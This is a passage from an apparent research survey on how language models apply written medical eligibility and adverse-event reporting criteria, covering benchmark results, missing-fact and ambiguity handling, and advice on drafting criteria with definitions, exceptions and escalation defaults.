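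Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the official document and the patient's details. They had to answer "eligible", "ineligible" or "undeterminable", and the prompt defined all three. They correctly classified between 93.2% and 98.6% of the eligible patients and between 86.5% and 97.3% of the ineligible ones. On the undeterminable cases, accuracy ranged from 44.6% (GPT-5.4) to 70.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). In nearly all the mistakes on these cases, the model declared the patient eligible.

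Seo and colleagues classify 196 of the 235 wrong answers as "information gap-filling", meaning that the model assumed a value for a missing fact. They gave this label to every undeterminable case that got a definite answer, so it probably covers two different mistakes. The model may have assumed the fact in some cases, but in others it seems to have overlooked the condition that made the fact necessary. Many errors came from ignoring a subheading that gave the aim of the treatment, which matters because the same drugs appear under several subheadings with different conditions. Most models also missed a requirement, stated only in a footnote, about which hospitals may prescribe certain immunotherapies.

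In both mistakes the model supplies an unstated fact rather than reading literally. This is roughly what Grice's driver does when he assumes that the garage is open. It is sensible in conversation, and often in medicine too. A doctor who finds no record of earlier treatment may reasonably suspect that there wasn't any, but a claims reviewer has to treat the same gap as missing evidence. So a model could be too literal with patient B and too charitable with patient D.

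Reading the criteria charitably can cost the hospital the whole payment if the agency later finds that the patient wasn't eligible. One cycle of an expensive drug typically costs between $2,200 and $4,400.

Some obvious remedies didn't work. Describing the document's structure to the models and telling them to check each condition in turn made no significant difference. Converting the document to plain structured text made all six models less accurate, apparently because the original layout had helped show which conditions belonged together. The two Claude models lost more than ten percentage points.

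The models did worst on uterine cancer, where they recognised only 16.7% of the undeterminable cases. Seo and colleagues link this to the complexity of the criteria. But ovarian cancer treatments also averaged 4.5 conditions, and the models recognised 63.5% of the undeterminable cases for that cancer. A few uterine treatments with up to eleven conditions, or the footnote about immunotherapies, might explain the difference better.

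No human reviewers took the test, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better. They might miss conditions too. After the cancer specialists had checked the benchmark, a nurse who reviews claims still found eleven cases that didn't fully reflect the criteria.

### Clause cards

In the Korean cases, a complete file would have settled the answer. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models notice when the rule itself has a gap. It covers Minnesota's 29 events and is built from *clause cards*, each of which describes a group of cases that have the same answer for the same legal reasons. One clause usually needs several cards, because some of its cases are reportable and others fall under an exclusion.

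Formally, a card is a tuple

$$c = (s, B, E, \rho, y, G, \Phi).$$

The right-hand column below is based on a card for patients harmed by a drug that someone should have known was dangerous for them.

| Part | Meaning | On the medication card |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | Type of event | Harm from a drug with a known serious risk |
| $B$ | *Boundary conditions*, the true-or-false tests on which the decision turns | The patient died or had a serious injury; the drug probably contributed; the serious risk was already known |
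| $E$ | Facts that establish the conditions | The drug, the known risk, the evidence of cause, the outcome and why the injury is serious |
| $\rho$ | A map from each condition to its facts | The record of an allergy, for example, establishes that the risk was known |
| $y$ | Verdict | Reportable |
| $G$ | Legal basis | The medication-error clause and three recommendations |
| $\Phi$ | Constraints that keep the facts consistent | If the patient died, the field for a serious injury stays empty |

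The conditions have to be jointly sufficient for the verdict, so the verdict follows whenever every condition has the value on the card. Han and colleagues also call the conditions necessary. They are necessary for a case to belong to this card, but not for the verdict, since an event can also be reportable for a different reason, such as a wrong dose. The separation makes each step easy to check, so boundary conditions are useful in drafting too.

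A language model, GPT-5.2, drafted the cards from the law and guidance, and people audited and corrected them. To turn a card into a case, the same model drew realistic details from a real Japanese incident report, filled in the facts and wrote a short narrative. Checks at each stage compared the result with the card, and the pipeline discarded any case that still failed after three attempts.

In one case from the medication card, a hospital patient has a documented heart-rhythm abnormality. The ordering system warns that promethazine, a drug for nausea, could be dangerous, but the patient receives it anyway. About ten minutes later their heart stops. Staff revive them, and they spend 72 hours in intensive care. The event meets all three conditions, so it is reportable.

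A second version leaves out the abnormality and the warning. Without them, the reaction may have been unforeseeable, and the guidance excludes such reactions. The model should ask whether anyone knew of a risk before the patient received the drug. Another model has the full list of facts and answers specific questions but refuses vague ones.

### When the specialists disagree

Eleven more cards describe cases in which all the facts are known but the law and guidance still don't determine the answer. Han and colleagues call these *gray-zone* cases. They publish the instructions for writing such cards but no finished example. As a boundary condition, they suggest a formal medication-safety review in which two specialties take opposite sides on a yes-or-no question. The following reconstruction applies this to the medication-error clause, using an invented drug and invented specialties.

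| Part | Reconstructed gray-zone card |
|---|---|
| Boundary conditions | The patient had a serious injury; the drug probably contributed; at a formal review, two specialties disagreed about whether the dose was an error |
| Facts | A high dose of a blood thinner; severe bleeding and 60 hours in intensive care; a finding that the drug contributed; cardiology's view that the dose was acceptable and haematology's view that it was too high |
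| Verdict | Uncertain |
| Legal basis | The medication-error clause and the guidance on serious injury, cause and medication errors |
| Constraints | The narrative must not contain words such as "uncertain" or "escalate", or quote the exclusion |

The case clearly meets the first two conditions. The guidance counts more than 48 hours of a higher level of care as a serious injury, and everyone agrees that the drug contributed. The answer therefore depends on whether there was a medication error. A wrong dose is an error, but the clause excludes reasonable differences in clinical judgment about doses.

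Haematology holds that the dose was not reasonable, and a hospital shouldn't be able to avoid a report just by finding a doctor who would have done the same. But because two qualified specialties disagreed, the event could still count as a reasonable difference, which isn't reportable. The guidance repeats the exclusion for reasonable differences without saying who decides or how much support a dose needs. Asking about the patient's weight or kidney function won't help if both specialties already took them into account. The model should pass the case to someone with the authority to decide.

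A cautious hospital might still prefer to report every such case. According to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2024), the state can sanction a hospital that fails to report an event on time. MHA already recommends reporting when the cause of a death is in doubt, and a hospital could apply the same default to a doubtful error. But each report obliges the hospital to analyse the causes, and the state publishes the events by institution. The purpose of the law doesn't clearly favour either choice. The Minnesota Department of Health describes the law as a quality improvement and accountability initiative, and a hospital might learn a lot from a disputed dose whether or not it was an error. Reporting by default is a defensible policy, but the hospital should decide whether to adopt it, and nobody will know there was a decision to make if a model just answers "reportable".

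### Results on 5,074 cases

Han and colleagues generated 3,455 complete cases, 1,362 with missing information and 257 uncertain ones. They gave fifteen models the full text of the law and the guidance, and allowed up to ten turns for questions and a final answer. They told the models to ask if a fact was missing, and to answer "uncertain" only if the law or guidance did not settle the question. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for eight of the models. The last column shows the percentage of uncertain cases that each model called reportable.

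| Model | Complete | Missing information | Uncertain | Uncertain cases called "reportable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 66.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6 | 92.4 | 65.4 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8 | 89.9 | 56.8 | 40.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3 | 82.0 | 46.3 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.4 | 70.0 | 37.7 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.0 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.8 | 67.9 | 6.2 | 75.5 |
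| MedGemma (27B) | 60.3 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 98.4 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 perform almost equally well on complete cases but very differently on uncertain ones. Of the 257 uncertain cases, GPT-5 recognised 20, called 186 reportable and called 51 non-reportable, even though "uncertain" was an available answer and the instructions explained when to use it. Its precision for "uncertain" was 35.7%, which means that it gave this answer about 56 times and 36 of those cases had a definite verdict.

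GPT-5.5 escalated 171 uncertain cases correctly and only about one other case by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 escalated 146 correctly and about 108 by mistake. A safety manager who relied on GPT-5.5 would waste very little time on needless escalations but would never see a third of the cases that needed a decision. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Claude, which ran without its optional extended reasoning, while the GPT models reasoned at medium effort.

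Han and colleagues attribute the wrong "reportable" verdicts to overconfidence. Another possible reason is that most of the facts given to the model in these cases support a "yes". In the reconstructed card, the patient has a serious injury and the drug contributed to it, so the only open question is whether there was an error. The Korean files also lacked only one or two facts and violated no condition, and the models mostly answered "eligible". If models judge by how much of a criterion a case appears to meet, they would make this kind of mistake in both tests. Neither study tested this explanation.

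### How a high average hides the failure

Overall, GPT-5 gave the correct verdict in 90.2% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 94.6%, which makes them look quite similar. The reason is that overall accuracy is an average weighted by the number of cases of each kind,

$$A = \frac{3455\,a_{\text{complete}} + 1362\,a_{\text{missing}} + 257\,a_{\text{uncertain}}}{5074}.$$

Uncertain cases make up 5.1% of the total. A model that never answered "uncertain" but got every other case right would score 94.9%, slightly more than GPT-5.5 did. If the three kinds of case counted equally, GPT-5.5 would score 85.4% and GPT-5 would score 64.5%.

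Neither weighting is correct. The 5.1% figure reflects how many cards of each kind the researchers wrote, not how often Minnesota's hospitals encounter a gray-zone event. An organisation that wants to know whether a model will escalate has to look at the uncertain cases separately.

The scores for missing information overstate the models' ability for a different reason. A model gets credit for a correct final verdict even if it never asked for the missing fact. GPT-OSS-120B asked no questions in 77.1% of these cases, yet its verdict was right in 67.9% of all of them. Even if it was right every time it asked a question, it must have guessed correctly in at least 45% of all the missing-information cases. GPT-5.5 asked no questions in 16.0% of them, so its score also includes some lucky guesses.

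Medical training didn't help. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, asked a question in only 0.3% of the cases with missing information and never answered "uncertain" in an uncertain case. Two other medical models did almost as badly. Han and colleagues suspect that medical training rewards confident answers in a single turn, but all three models are also fairly small or old, which may contribute.

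The benchmark also checks the reasons models give. When GPT-5.5 reached the right verdict, its explanation addressed 88.0% of the boundary conditions, according to a *judge model* (a language model that assesses whether a text meets a requirement). Han and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct verdicts for wrong or hallucinated reasons. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because the prompt asked for a concise explanation, so a model may have considered a condition without mentioning it.

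### Synthetic cases and ninety checks

The narratives are tidier than real files. They average 170 words for complete cases and 281 for uncertain ones, whereas a real record can be long, disorganised and full of abbreviations. A model can request a fact and get a reliable reply, instead of having to search a hospital's records. The pipeline also discarded cases that its own checking model couldn't match to the card, so the remaining ones may be unusually easy for a language model to interpret.

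The uncertain cases may also be too easy because their cards must name concrete facts, such as a formal review that ended in disagreement. A narrative containing such a fact gives the model a strong hint. In a real hospital, the doctor who writes the report may not realise that anyone would dispute the dose, so the report may lack that hint. The hints make GPT-5's result look worse, and they suggest that GPT-5.5's 66.5% could overstate how well it would do on real reports.

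The 257 cases also come from only eleven cards, with about 23 versions of each, and none of the cards concerns the clauses on patient protection. A model that misunderstands one ambiguity may fail every version of it, so the scores are better evidence about these eleven gaps in one state's rules than about gaps in general. The scores for the commercial models are also out of date, because those models have newer successors. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5, so the newest models may fail less often.

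Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases, 30 of each kind. They rated the narratives as realistic, with averages between 4.50 and 4.63 out of 5. They agreed with the verdict in 28 of the 30 complete cases, that a necessary fact was missing in 29 of the 30 incomplete cases, and that the policy was ambiguous in all 30 uncertain cases. With a sample of only 30, though, they might still have rejected up to about one in ten of all the uncertain cases. If about 7% of the verdicts on complete cases are debatable, as the two disagreements suggest, the difference between 97.0% and 98.6% doesn't show which model is better.

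The experts worked together, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with each other. The questionnaire also showed them the benchmark's verdict and asked whether they agreed with it. This is an easier question than the models had to answer, and some experts who would accept "uncertain" when shown it might have chosen "reportable" on their own.

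## Drafting criteria that state their edge cases

People writing a new criterion can settle in advance many questions of the kind that Minnesota's reporting law left open. Legislative drafters have published a good deal of advice on how to do this, and OpenAI now gives similar advice to people who write rules for a model to apply. Most of this advice rests on experience, but some experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of it, using social media posts, essays and news summaries rather than insurance claims.

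### The therapy criterion, redrafted

The original criterion was "The patient has completed at least six weeks of physical therapy without improvement." The redraft below is also invented, and a real insurer would need clinicians to choose the numbers.

> Purpose: This requirement is meant to avoid operating on patients who would have recovered with physical therapy. Use the purpose to choose between possible meanings of the words below, but not to waive a condition or add an exception. If an answer would defeat the purpose, give it anyway and flag the file for a reviewer.
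>
> Rule: The requirement is met if conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all true or the harm exception applies.
>
> Condition 1: The patient attended 10 or more sessions.
>
> Condition 2: The last session was on day 36 or later, counting the day of the first session as day 1.
>
> Condition 3: The patient did not improve.
>
> Harm exception: The file contains a note that a treating doctor or physical therapist ended the therapy because it was making the patient's back worse.
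>
> "Session" means 20 minutes or more of exercises for the patient's back, supervised by a licensed physical therapist in person or by video.
>
> "Improve" means that the patient's pain score, from 0 to 10, was lower by 2 points or more at the last session than at the first.
>
> Sessions that count: Count only sessions that took place in the 12 months ending on the day of the request and after any earlier back operation.
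>
> Conflicts: If another page of the policy gives a different number or length, follow this page.
>
> Examples: Met: 10 sessions, the last on day 36, pain from 8 to 7. Not met: 12 sessions, the last on day 40, pain from 8 to 6. Not met: 10 sessions, the last on day 35, pain still 8, patient stopped because of a new job.
>
> Missing facts: If the file lacks a fact that could change the answer, answer "cannot be determined", name the fact and ask the clinic for it. If therapy ended before day 36 and the file gives no reason, the reason is such a fact. If the clinic does not reply within 14 days, send the file to a reviewer.
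>
> Anything else: If this page does not settle the case, answer "cannot be determined", quote the words in doubt and send the file to a reviewer. Do not refuse the operation in the meantime.
>
> Answer: Write "met", "not met" or "cannot be determined", then mark each condition and the exception as true, false or unknown.

The redraft is roughly 500 tokens, nearly thirty times as long as the original. It happens to fall within the 400 to 600 tokens recommended in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers an open model that classifies text according to whatever written policy the user supplies. OpenAI says that early testing suggests this range is optimal, and that the model can still give reasonable results with about 10,000 tokens. It publishes no figures for this and tells users to experiment.

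### Defined terms

The definition of "session" settles whether patient E's video therapy counts. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024), written for the lawyers who draft bills for the UK government, distinguishes definitions that use "means", which replace a term's ordinary meaning, from those that use "includes", which only adjust it. The redraft uses "means", so it excludes massage whether or not the insurer had thought about it. If it had said that physical therapy "includes" supervised video sessions, E would qualify, but somebody would still have to decide about massage.

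The ordinary meaning of a term can influence readers even after it has been redefined, so the Office advises against misleading labels, such as defining "child" as a young person in care. *Harnessing Vagueness* (Kuenle, 2024), a seminar for drafters in Minnesota, cites a California definition of "fish" that includes invertebrates, so the state may protect bumblebees as fish. The seminar's other example is a rule in which "hospitals" includes day care centres, a definition few readers would think to look up. A model that has the whole criterion in its prompt doesn't need to look up the definition, but it could still revert to the ordinary meaning. This is partly why the redraft defines "session", a fairly neutral word, instead of "physical therapy".

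It matters a lot who writes the definitions. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), experts wrote criteria for grading research reports, and a language model then expanded them with qualifiers and examples. The expansion reduced agreement between a judge model and human experts from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56 (1 is perfect agreement). The researchers think the additions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

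In Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five judge models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored news summaries against a written guideline. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. Agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. On two other tasks, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

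So clearer wording can make several models agree on an interpretation the author didn't intend. If an insurer let a model define "session", the model might exclude video, and every reviewer would then refuse E. The definition has to come from someone who knows what the criterion is meant to cover. OpenAI had outside organisations, including Common Sense Media, help refine the edge cases in its policies on content for teenagers. That seems sensible, although OpenAI reports no comparison with policies written without such help.

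### Limits and units

Kuenle asks whether "between the ages of 17 and 45" includes people who are 17 or 45. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel avoids this problem by writing "25% or more", which it prefers to "not less than 25%" because readers understand positive statements more easily. Its example of a fictional law requires companies to report their sales of carbonated pineapple soft drinks, defined as having an alcoholic strength of "1.2% or less". The reporting year begins "with the day on which this section comes into force", so it includes that day.

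Even a phrase that looks as precise as "six weeks" needs its edge cases stated. A patient whose first session is on a Monday and whose last is on the Friday of the sixth week has been in therapy for 40 days, counting both days. A literal reader who converts six weeks into 42 days would reject this patient, even though they finished the course. Condition 2 therefore requires only that therapy reached its sixth week, which starts on day 36. The minimum of 10 sessions deals with patient C, and the 2-point fall in pain deals with the patient whose score went from eight to seven.

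Pain is a crude measure of improvement, and a precise number can hide how crude it is. Kuenle lists "reasonable", "adequate" and "sufficient" among the words that drafters should watch for, but adds that vagueness is often desirable or even necessary. OpenAI is stricter and advises against words like "generally" and "usually". An insurer might reasonably keep "without improvement" vague and have a doctor judge it. That takes a doctor's time, and the insurer would have to tell a model to refer every such file to the doctor. No published experiment seems to have tested numerical limits separately from other changes to a criterion, so the case for them rests on drafters' experience.

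### One condition per line

Separating the conditions makes gaps easier to see, because each line has to be true or false on its own, but it doesn't close them by itself. The original sentence combined an amount of treatment, a length of time and an outcome, so patient C could meet the time requirement without having had much therapy.

The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel suggests labelling complex conditions, as in a law under which a regulator may act "if any of conditions A to E is met". It also recommends stating the legal effect before the conditions and making clear whether all of them must be met or only one. "Or" can be ambiguous, since it may or may not allow both alternatives. The Office warns that drafters can overdo such lists, because readers usually want to find out what they have to do rather than what condition A is.

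Asking a model about the conditions together gives different results from asking about them separately. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had two older models judge whether responses had followed each part of an instruction. They measured the models' agreement with people using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank everything in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated.

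| Model | All questions in one request | One question per request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.166 | 0.445 |

When the models answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect that an early impression of the response influenced the later answers. The models that called incomplete Korean files "eligible" made a similar mistake, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same. Asking each question separately helped less on essays, and for a few criteria it reduced GPT-4o's agreement with people.

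Listing the criteria may not help. When Han and Kim did this, agreement among their judges fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556. For the therapy criterion, the results favour four separate requests per file, one for each condition and one for the exception, with a fixed rule for combining the answers. In Huynh's experiment, however, asking separately produced less agreement with people than asking for one overall score. This may be because the combined score counted every "yes" equally, although some parts of an instruction matter more than others. That problem doesn't arise for an insurer that requires all three conditions, because it doesn't have to weigh them.

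### Exceptions and precedence

Patient B needs an exception. The Scottish Government's *Drafting Matters!* advises stating exceptions separately and making the main proposition prominent, and the UK manual gives similar advice. An exception also needs its own conditions. "Unless therapy is harmful" would leave open who decides this and on what evidence, whereas the redraft requires a clinician's note.

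In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of written exceptions. They divided the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, into three parts: short descriptions of each label, such as "rude" or "threat"; the principles behind the policy; and details of what each label covers and exempts. The models received the short descriptions alone, the descriptions with either of the other parts, or all three parts. Two of the researchers classified 4,000 posts to provide the correct answers, and a third settled their disagreements.

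In a random sample of 1,000 posts, models that had only the labels flagged far more posts than the people did. Adding the details roughly halved the number they flagged. It also improved their F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's existing system scored 0.22, because it flagged only a few posts, all of them correctly.

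This suggests that writing out exceptions helps, but the details also narrowed the definitions, so the exceptions may explain only part of the improvement. The F1 scores also depend on about 27 posts, since people judged only 2.7% of the random sample to be unsafe. Between 95% and 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same however much of the policy it received, which is roughly what one would expect if the details mattered mainly in edge cases.

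Writing out an exception raises the question of when it applies. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 were both given the full policy, but Gemma often called posts rude that Qwen called safe. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions. Stating which takes precedence might have helped, but Bluesky would first have had to decide. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time.

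OpenAI advises policy writers to state which rule wins in a conflict. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel discourages the phrase "subject to", because it doesn't show whether the other provision adds a condition, makes an exception or sets a different rule. In the redraft, the word "or" gives the exception priority over the conditions. The line on conflicts deals with the page that calls for twelve weeks, unless that page also includes an instruction to follow it. An insurer with a long policy would do better to rank all its pages in one place.

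It is unclear whether such rankings help models. OpenAI found that when models had to apply several policies at once, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was accurate 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%. Those figures show that the task is hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from conflicts.

An author can also write too many exceptions. Kuenle quotes a park regulation that uses about thirty verbs to say that people may not prune, cut, saw, climb, carve, paint or otherwise harm a tree. Each verb is another term to interpret, and a long list suggests that the author meant to allow anything it omits. He prefers to describe what the items have in common. For example, "and other products that degrade on exposure to light and air" tells readers more than "including but not limited to". The harm exception does this by covering any way therapy makes a back worse, so it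 doesn't need a list of injuries.

### How far the purpose reaches

Drafters who state a criterion's purpose also need to state how a model may use it. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel distinguishes an overview, which helps readers find their way, from a purpose clause, which affects how they interpret other provisions. It warns that courts may give an overview an unintended effect. It also finds it unhelpful to define a term "unless the context otherwise requires", because readers then have to guess when the context does. A criterion that states its purpose but not how to use it has the same defect. One model might use the purpose to excuse a patient who attended nine sessions, and another might ignore the purpose.

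The redraft lets the model use the purpose only to interpret unclear wording. Another insurer could choose to give the model more authority and let it approve operations based on the purpose. Either way, it helps to give the model a way to report a conflict between the wording and the purpose. Under the redraft, it can answer "not met" and flag the file.

There is a little evidence that stating reasons helps. Models did better with Bluesky's principles than with the labels alone, particularly the Qwen models, but when models already had the details, adding the principles led them to flag slightly more posts. The principles also included guidelines on which kinds of expression to protect, so these results don't isolate the effect of stating a purpose. No experiment seems to have tested a sentence that limits how far a purpose may override the wording, or an instruction to flag conflicts.

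### Examples on both sides of the line

Examples show where a boundary lies when a reader might misunderstand the rule. OpenAI recommends four to six short examples near the boundary, on both sides, and Anthropic also advises covering edge cases. The redraft has three examples, each at or next to a limit. In the second, a fall of exactly 2 points counts as an improvement.

The measured benefits are modest and depend on the model. In *ResearchRubrics*, putting brief examples inside the criteria raised agreement between judge and experts by 1.2 to 2.8 points out of 100. In Huynh's experiment, GPT-4o agreed more with human graders on all 13 essay criteria when it received three graded essays and some context. For word choice in one set of essays, its $\tau$ rose from 0.452 to 0.554. But Llama's $\tau$ fell from 0.547 to 0.507 on the same criterion, and its results on the other criteria were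 mixed.

Majumdar and colleagues tried replacing Bluesky's principles and details with examples, giving the models ten past decisions for each label and some safe posts. With typical examples of each label, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59, almost the same as its 0.60 with the written policy, but at 2.7 times the cost. Gemma 4 did somewhat worse with examples than with the policy and ran about 6.5 times slower because many of the examples contained images.

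Choosing the past decisions most similar to the post in question gave worse results than using typical ones, because the models flagged too much. The similar posts all came from Bluesky's moderation records, so each label's examples were posts that Bluesky had flagged. Near misses with the opposite answer might have worked better. The refund requests also looked trivial beside worse ones, which is another reason to be careful about which cases appear next to each other.

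*Case as Judge* (2026) decides new cases without consulting a written policy. Each past case that is similar enough to the new one counts as a vote for its own label, and moderators change the policy by relabelling cases. The researchers chose this method because minor changes in a policy's wording can alter a model's decisions on the same content. The redraft carries the same risk. A line added for patient E could change the answer for patient A, and an insurer would only find out by testing it. But voting by similarity gives a refused patient no rule to read or dispute. It would also have trouble with B, whose file resembles those of patients who simply gave up.

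### Missing facts, silence and the answer

A rule for missing facts has to say which of them matter. Suppose that each condition, $c_1$ to $c_3$, and the exception, $x$, has the value 1 if it is true, 0 if it is false and ½ if the file doesn't show which. The redraft's verdict is then

$$V = \max\bigl(\min(c_1, c_2, c_3),\ x\bigr),$$

where 1 means "met", 0 means "not met" and ½ means "cannot be determined". If a patient attended only two sessions and the clinic never recorded a pain score, the values are $c_1 = 0$ and $c_3 = ½$. The smallest of the three conditions is 0, so unless the exception might apply, the answer is "not met" and nobody needs to chase the score. Patient D attended 12 sessions on unknown dates, so $c_2 = ½$ and the verdict is ½. The dates matter, and the model should ask for them.

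The exception needs more care. If a file that doesn't mention harm always gave $x = ½$, no patient who failed a condition could get a firm "not met". If such a file always gave $x = 0$, patient B would be refused whenever a clinic forgot to attach the therapist's note. The redraft therefore treats the reason as missing only when therapy ended early and the file doesn't explain why.

When the wording itself is in doubt, a separate default in the redraft sends the file to a reviewer. OpenAI also recommends human review for ambiguous cases, but its template uses only the labels 0 and 1. Its sample spam policy lowers unclear content by one level of severity while somebody seeks clarification. That default is workable because it settles what happens in the meantime, but the two labels can't show how many decisions were provisional.

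A model may not answer "cannot be determined" even when that option is offered, as GPT-5's results on Minnesota's uncertain cases showed. Models also have to ask about the right fact. In the same test, Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 77.6 out of 100 for how well its questions matched the withheld facts. The redraft makes the model mark each condition as true, false or unknown, which should at least show a supervisor where it guessed. Whether this also makes models guess less is untested.

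In *ResearchRubrics*, judges and experts agreed about 20 points less when "partially satisfied" was an option than when they had only two options. This is weak evidence against offering "cannot be determined" as a third answer. Even people who choose at random agree less often with three categories than with two. "Partially satisfied" is also a matter of degree, while "cannot be determined" depends on a plain fact, such as whether the file contains the date of the last session.

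OpenAI recommends asking for a short rationale that cites the rule, because this makes gpt-oss-safeguard reason more carefully. But in Han and Kim's results on medical conversations, a published grading template that asks for an explanation before the verdict had the lowest agreement with doctors, 0.062 below the ordinary guideline. The template differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause. A rationale is still useful to the person who reviews the file, whatever its effect on accuracy.

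### Six patients under both versions

The table shows the results of applying both versions to the five earlier patients, with some details added, and to a new patient, F. Patient F filmed 12 half-hour exercise sessions at home, and each morning a licensed therapist watched the latest recording and sent written corrections.

| Patient | What the file shows | Original wording | Redraft | What decides it |
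|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 sessions over 40 days, pain still 8 | Met | Met | All three conditions are true |
| B | 8 sessions, therapist's note that therapy was making the back worse and had to end in week four | Not met | Met | Harm exception |
| C | 2 sessions, in weeks one and six, pain still 8 | Arguably met | Not met | Condition 1 |
| D | 12 sessions without dates, pain still 8 | No answer | Cannot be determined; ask the clinic for the dates | Missing facts |
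| E | 12 live video sessions over 40 days, pain still 8 | Unclear | Met | Definition of "session" |
| F | 12 filmed sessions over 40 days, pain still 8 | Unclear | Cannot be determined; send to a reviewer | Default for silence |

The wording that settled E's case is ambiguous in F's. A therapist who watches a recording the next day is arguably supervising "by video", but arguably isn't supervising at all, since the exercises are already over. More facts about F wouldn't resolve this. The purpose doesn't resolve it either, because the answer would depend on whether delayed corrections work as well as live ones, which neither the file nor the criterion shows.

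The default means that F isn't refused while a reviewer decides. If the reviewer thinks recordings shouldn't count, the insurer can add "live" before "video", and the next patient like F will get an immediate answer. Refusing every unclear case instead would save reviewers' time but turn away patients like F, while approving them all would sometimes mean paying for operations that proper therapy might have prevented. The default applies only if the model identifies the case as unclear. If it takes "by video" to cover recordings, it will answer "met" without sending the case to a reviewer.

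The default also doesn't help when the redraft gives a clear answer that its author would reject. Suppose that therapy reduces a patient's pain from 8 to 4, but one foot grows steadily weaker. Condition 3 is unambiguously false because the pain score fell by more than 2 points, so the answer is "not met". Only the instruction to flag answers that defeat the purpose could protect this patient, and it would work only if the model recognised that less pain doesn't mean the patient is recovering.

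## Finding and repairing ambiguous criteria before use

An insurer would rather find a gap in its criteria by testing them on an invented file than through a patient's complaint. A simple way to look for gaps is to give several readers the same criterion and the same case and see whether they agree. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of agreement in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, with language models as the readers and rules for chatbots as the criteria.

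### Measuring disagreement

The measure needs a group of reasonable interpreters. He and colleagues count an interpreter as reasonable if its approach relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical support and doesn't contradict itself. Each interpreter decides whether a case complies with the rule. If a fraction $p$ of them answer yes, the *entropy* of their verdicts is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

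It is 0 bits when everyone agrees and 1 bit when they split evenly. For twelve interpreters, the values are as follows.

| Split | 12 to 0 | 11 to 1 | 10 to 2 | 9 to 3 | 8 to 4 | 7 to 5 | 6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |

A rule's score is its average entropy over many cases, so different patterns of disagreement can produce the same score. An average of 0.41 could mean one dissenter in every case, or an even split in two cases out of five and unanimity in the rest. The second pattern is more useful to a drafter, because a single gap in the rule may explain all the divided cases.

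He and colleagues assembled two sets of interpreters. The first consisted of five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, with no instructions on how to interpret the rules. The second used a single model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each case under twelve different instructions adapted from the conventions American lawyers use to interpret statutes. One instruction is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and another is to treat any list as complete.

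The rules were 56 principles that Anthropic had published for training Claude, reworded as requirements such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." The cases were 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models split most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that responses must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so the models probably disagreed about whether a reply on an unrelated topic, such as baking bread, has to mention it. If so, the rule is missing a statement of when it applies.

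The two panels sometimes gave opposite results. The five models disagreed about the equality rule more than about any other, but its results were the most stable of all 56 rules when one model applied different instructions. The rule against torture and slavery was among the five whose results varied most across the twelve instructions, although the five models were unanimous about it in 76% of cases. Perhaps each model interpreted the equality rule in its own way, whatever the instructions. An organisation that tests its criteria on only one model could therefore miss an ambiguity that appears when it switches to another.

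### How models read without instructions

He and colleagues also tested how models read a rule without being told how to interpret it. Each model judged the cases with no instruction, with an instruction to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and with an instruction to serve the rule's purpose even where that conflicted with its text. For the cases where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which verdict matched the one the model gave without instructions.

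On average, all five models leaned towards the broad, purpose-based reading, but this varied by rule. Most models gave a narrow reading to a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions, while the broad reading entirely dominated for a rule about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security".

This seems to conflict with Nunes and colleagues' finding that wording usually affects models more than purpose does. But unlike "no dogs", which has an obvious literal meaning, "support and encourage life" barely has one, so a reader must rely mostly on the rule's purpose. The therapy criterion is closer to "no dogs", so an insurer can't safely infer from these results that models will read it broadly.

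### Telling the judges how to interpret

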